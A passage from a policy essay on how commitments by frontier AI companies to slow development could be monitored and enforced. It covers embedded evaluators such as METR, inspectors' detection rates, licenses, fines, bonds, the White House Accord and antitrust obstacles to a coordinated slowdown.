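The companies were more cautious in private. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites a Reuters report that both were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. They feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One proposal under discussion would bar evaluators from working inside more than one company at a time. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

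Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can remove information in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Evaluators with less access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

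Anthropic compared the arrangement to the way regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But banks can't refuse those examiners, while Anthropic chooses its evaluators and can end the arrangement.

METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The article also cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

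OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, they can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls well short of an employee's access. The four organizations can't read OpenAI's internal messages and won't check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Apollo's team will stay for four months, and Transluce's first project will last six weeks.

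The rules on staff testimony are particularly strict. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It may at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Employees may also hesitate to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. Whatever the reason, employees who have seen colleagues dismissed are likely to be more careful about what they tell an inspector.

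### What METR found and could not show

METR's review of Anthropic that autumn shows what insiders can discover and what they may have to leave out. METR began the work in August, before Amodei's promise, and Anthropic treats it as separate from the new program.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have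 checked these claims.

Readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is an example of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off within a single company, because the best evidence of how fast Anthropic was moving would also have helped its rivals catch up.

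### Detection rates and the real cost of monitoring

What inspectors can detect depends on what the agreement forbids. A large training run needs many chips and a lot of power, so inspectors have several ways to notice one. Amodei has proposed that a company wait before using a new model to develop its successors. This would be much harder to check, because the company's chips and electricity use would look much the same whichever model was helping the researchers. Inspectors would need internal records and honest staff.

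A limit on the speed of progress would be even harder to check. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true rate of improvement were as low as 1.3 times the earlier rate or as high as 3 times. If a law had capped the rate at 1.5 times, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was breaking it, even after eleven weeks inside the company with its cooperation.

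Combining different kinds of evidence helps only if they don't all fail together. Suppose factory checks would catch 63% of secret projects, power monitoring 50% and reports from staff 30%. If the three methods worked independently, together they would catch 87%. But a project that used unregistered chips at an unknown site, with a few loyal staff, might evade all three.

Inspectors are cheap to employ. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's review took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews. At that rate, about a dozen people could monitor five companies all year. Even if a treaty needed a hundred times as many, their salaries would be a small fraction of the cost of a data center.

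Inspections could make a pause harder to sustain if they leak secrets. In the simplified version of Gan's model, if inspections made the leader's ideas spread 50% faster, the laggard would catch up in about 9.7 months instead of 12. The leader would then need about a quarter more monitoring to deter a breakout, which might leak more secrets. Since expensive monitoring shortens a pause, checks that reveal less could make one last longer.

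A neutral evaluator who reported only whether each side had complied would expose fewer secrets than a rival's own inspectors. A conditional pause between companies might work this way, with one trusted evaluator inside all of them. But the companies have discussed barring evaluators from working for several rivals at once.

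## Which commitments need courts, regulators or posted money behind them?

A promise that isn't self-enforcing lasts only if someone can make breaking it cost more than it gains. A penalty does this when

**chance of detection × chance of collecting × penalty > gain from breaking the rule**

A penalty has to be larger if the company might never pay it. Suppose that ending a pause early would be worth $10 billion to a company, and that inspectors would notice half the time. If the company would certainly have to pay if caught, any penalty above $20 billion would deter it. If there were an even chance that it would by then be bankrupt, or too powerful for a court to control, the penalty would have to exceed $40 billion.

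| Commitment | What a violator loses | When the enforcer has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Part of the prize | After the company has won |
| Public promise to pause | Reputation | Never, because nobody enforces it |
| License | The right to train or sell a model | Before or during training |
| Fine | Part of its income | After an investigation, which can take years |
| White House Accord | Nothing under the law | Never |
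| Bond or escrow account | Money it has already handed over | As soon as inspectors find a violation |

The later the enforcer has to act, the more power the violator may have gained in the meantime.

### Licenses for large training runs

Under a licensing system, a developer would need government permission before starting a training run above a certain size. A regulator that found an unlicensed run could stop it before the developer gained anything. Each developer would also know that its licensed rivals faced the same limits. In the earlier example of five laboratories, each gained 4 by carrying on while the others paused. If carrying on meant an 80% chance of losing a license worth more than 5, all five would pause.

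The FRONTIER Act, a bill with sponsors from both parties, would give the US government a weaker power than licensing. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding "an imminent catastrophic risk". A developer could therefore start without the government's approval, which a license would require, and continue until the government found a danger. Finding it in time may be hard, since even METR, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, could not measure the company's progress precisely.

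Other proposals go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Crowell & Moring also describes a planned bill from Representative Ro Khanna that would make employees criminally liable for deploying unauthorized systems or disabling safeguards. A prison sentence could deter an engineer or manager even if the company could easily afford a fine.

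None of these bills has become law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump can veto what they pass. Politico reported that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require audits when companies use AI to build better AI (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

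Developers outside a licensing system limit how strict it can be. Take the safety race with three firms whose capabilities are 1.5, 1.3 and 1.05, and enmity of 0.5. A government licenses the first two, but the third is abroad. The author's calculations give these results:

| Minimum safety the license requires | Winner | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.40 | 60% |
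| 0.5 | Leader | 0.70 | 30% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | Leader | 0.90 | 10% |
| 1.0 | Foreign firm | 0.55 | 45% |

A minimum safety level of 0.7 raises the leader's safety to 0.9, because the second firm can no longer undercut it by taking fewer precautions. But if the license requires complete safety, the foreign firm can overtake the leader and still have a 55% chance of building safe AI. It prefers that to losing to a firm that builds safe AI, which is worth only 0.5 to it. If the foreign firm's capability were 1.3, any minimum above 0.4 would let it win, and few governments would accept that.

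Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are just over four months behind the best closed American ones. Many of these open-weight models come from China. A license that delayed American companies by much more than four months could let their developers catch up, although they would probably slow down too if they had less American work to copy. A regulator also couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded.

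### Are existing penalties large enough?

Several American states already regulate the most advanced developers. Tam explains in *United States* that since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

Under California's law, the state can penalize a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework. The law doesn't limit how fast a company may develop AI, but a company could give a promise to pause some legal force by putting it in the framework. The company could later remove the promise, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

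The European Union can impose much larger fines. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

Even these fines are small compared with what a lead might be worth. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to go public at valuations of $1 trillion or more. If breaking a rule raised the value of a $1 trillion company by 1%, the company would gain $10 billion. The table assumes the company has a turnover of $50 billion and a 50% chance of being caught.

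| Penalty | Maximum | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| European Union, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | $0.75 billion |
| Smallest penalty that would deter it | $20 billion | $10 billion |

To deter this company, the European fine would have to be 40% of turnover instead of 3%.

The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. If the company made a quarter of its sales there, it could lose $12.5 billion a year, more than eight times the maximum fine. The threat of that loss might deter a company from releasing a dangerous model, but a company that kept the model to itself and used it to build the next one would have less to lose.

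Illinois's audits could make violations more likely to be detected. If they raised the chance of detection from 30% to 90%, the penalty needed to deter a violation worth $10 billion would fall from about $33 billion to $11 billion. But the audits don't begin until 2028, which may be too late for the dangers that Amodei described in September 2026.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The Accord is voluntary and has no legal penalty, so it fails the test even if a company would gain little by breaking it.

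The White House AI Accord could still matter in court. Schildkraut (2026), in *White House AI Accord Could Reshape Reasonable Care*, raises the possibility that it will influence how much care the law expects of a developer. If a signatory skipped its audits and its AI then harmed someone, the victim's lawyers could argue that the company had ignored a standard its own industry accepted. That might encourage companies to keep their auditors, but it would do little to slow development.

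### Money posted in advance

A company could back its promise with a bond, perhaps in escrow, where an independent custodian holds the money until the company has met the agreed terms.

The size of the bond depends on the chance of detection and on whether the company keeps what it gained by cheating. With a gain of $10 billion, the author's calculation gives:

| Chance of detection | Bond needed if the company keeps its gain | Bond needed if detection cancels the gain |
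|---|---|---|
| 90% | $11.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 50% | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 30% | $33.3 billion | $23.3 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $90 billion |

If inspectors catch the company early enough to stop its training run, it gains nothing from breaking its commitment. A smaller bond is therefore enough when inspections are good, because they make detection more likely and leave the company less to gain.

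Posting a bond costs an honest company much less than the bond itself. If money in escrow earned four percentage points less than the company could earn elsewhere, a $20 billion bond would cost it $800 million a year. False alarms would add to this cost. If inspectors caught cheats 50% of the time but also wrongly accused an honest company 5% of the time, the bond would have to rise to $22.2 billion, and the honest company would expect to lose $1.1 billion of it.

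Tan proposes that a country or company post money before deploying AGI and forfeit the money if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. A penalty due only after an existential disaster would be useless because nobody would be left to collect it.

The money could sit in escrow or back a catastrophe bond. In an ordinary catastrophe bond, investors receive interest but lose their capital if a specified disaster happens. That would protect a developer from the cost of its own mistakes, so Tan's proposal requires the developer to supply the capital itself.

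Tan calculates that the bond should be twice the harm a disaster would do to each country, because a country that deploys endangers both. In the earlier example, where a disaster does 10 units of harm to each country, a country without a bond deploys once the prize exceeds 1.25, although deployment benefits the two countries together only if the prize exceeds 6.25. With a bond of 20, a country deploys only once the prize exceeds 6.25.

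That calculation assumes a country loses the bond only if its AI turns out to be unsafe, which has a 20% chance. Under the rule Tan describes, the country would lose the bond whenever it deployed without a certificate, so a bond of only 4 would be enough. If inspectors had a 50% chance of noticing the deployment, the bond would have to be 8.

Tan accepts that nobody could post a bond worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and thinks bonds would work best against severe but survivable failures. Even then, a country that expected to dominate its rival might be willing to forfeit the money. Sharing the prize would reduce the bond required, from 20 to 10 in Tan's formula if the loser received 20%.

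The main advantage of a bond over a fine or a windfall clause is that a custodian already holds the money, so nobody has to collect it from a powerful winner. Two rival states would need a custodian whose accounts neither could seize. They would also have to agree on who issues safety certificates, because the custodian would need credible certificates to know when to keep the money.

Liability laws, by contrast, make a company pay for damage after it happens. Crowell & Moring mentions two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. Such laws give a developer a reason to prevent accidents it could afford to pay for. But a company worth $1 trillion that caused $4 trillion in damage could pay for at most a quarter of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to prevent damage on that scale.

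### Competition law can forbid the agreement itself

A pledge between laboratories is easier to enforce if courts will uphold it, but an American court might instead penalize the laboratories for signing it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements, including price fixing and simple limits on output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing each agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

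A joint slowdown might count as a limit on output under antitrust law, because rivals would be agreeing to develop products more slowly than if they competed. Courts may not accept safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a professional body's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous work. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all.

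Other lawyers think antitrust law leaves companies more room to cooperate. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent catastrophes increase output and are therefore lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies made their position worse by talking about slowing down. In his view, they could have developed safety procedures together and let those procedures slow releases.

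European law carries a similar risk. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. A pact to slow AI for safety has a different aim, but AI companies could face the same accusation if they agreed that none of them would exceed a shared safety standard.

Four consumers in the United States sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the slowdown in September 2026. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that they want to represent subscribers nationwide and claim that the slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They would still have to prove that the companies had agreed to slow down.

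The potential damages are large because American law triples them in private antitrust cases. Suppose 10 million people each paid $20 a month, and a one-year slowdown made their subscriptions 10% less valuable. Subscribers would have lost $240 million, and the companies would owe $720 million. A company could face a far larger penalty for agreeing to slow down than it would face in California for breaking its own safety framework.

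### What the existing exemption covers

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to companies that do research together. Courts must judge such a venture by the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government, private plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, which would be $240 million in the example instead of $720 million.

Holland & Knight calls this protection partial. A shared laboratory for safety research fits the Act well, but the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture, unless the restriction is needed to protect confidential information. A promise by each company to slow its own research is such a restriction, so the Act generally does not protect it, even though it needs protection more than a shared laboratory does.

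### Guidance, an exemption or a law

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Altman's view that safety work need not wait for an antitrust exemption. He is probably right about much of that work, because a company can let in outside evaluators, improve its safeguards or delay its own model without making any agreement with a rival. But a binding agreement between rivals to slow down together may need an exemption.

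Antitrust officials make a similar distinction. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. The statement is a good model for warnings about dangerous AI behavior, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate release dates or development speed.

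The Justice Department was considering new guidance on AI safety that autumn. Companies can already ask it for a business review letter, which states whether it would challenge a particular plan. Such a letter would reduce a plan's legal risk, but customers could still sue. In December 2024, the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* found no replacement as of July 2026.

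Only Congress can create a new antitrust exemption. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that reduce competition.

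Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators secured a narrower antitrust exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, it covers information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Congress was still negotiating the bill at the start of December. Even if the exemption survives, it would let companies warn each other about a dangerous model but not agree to stop building it.

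A law that imposed the same wait on every developer would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with one another. The law could also set a penalty for cheating, which a private pledge would struggle to do. Companies could lobby for it together, since American courts generally protect joint lobbying, even for laws that would reduce competition.
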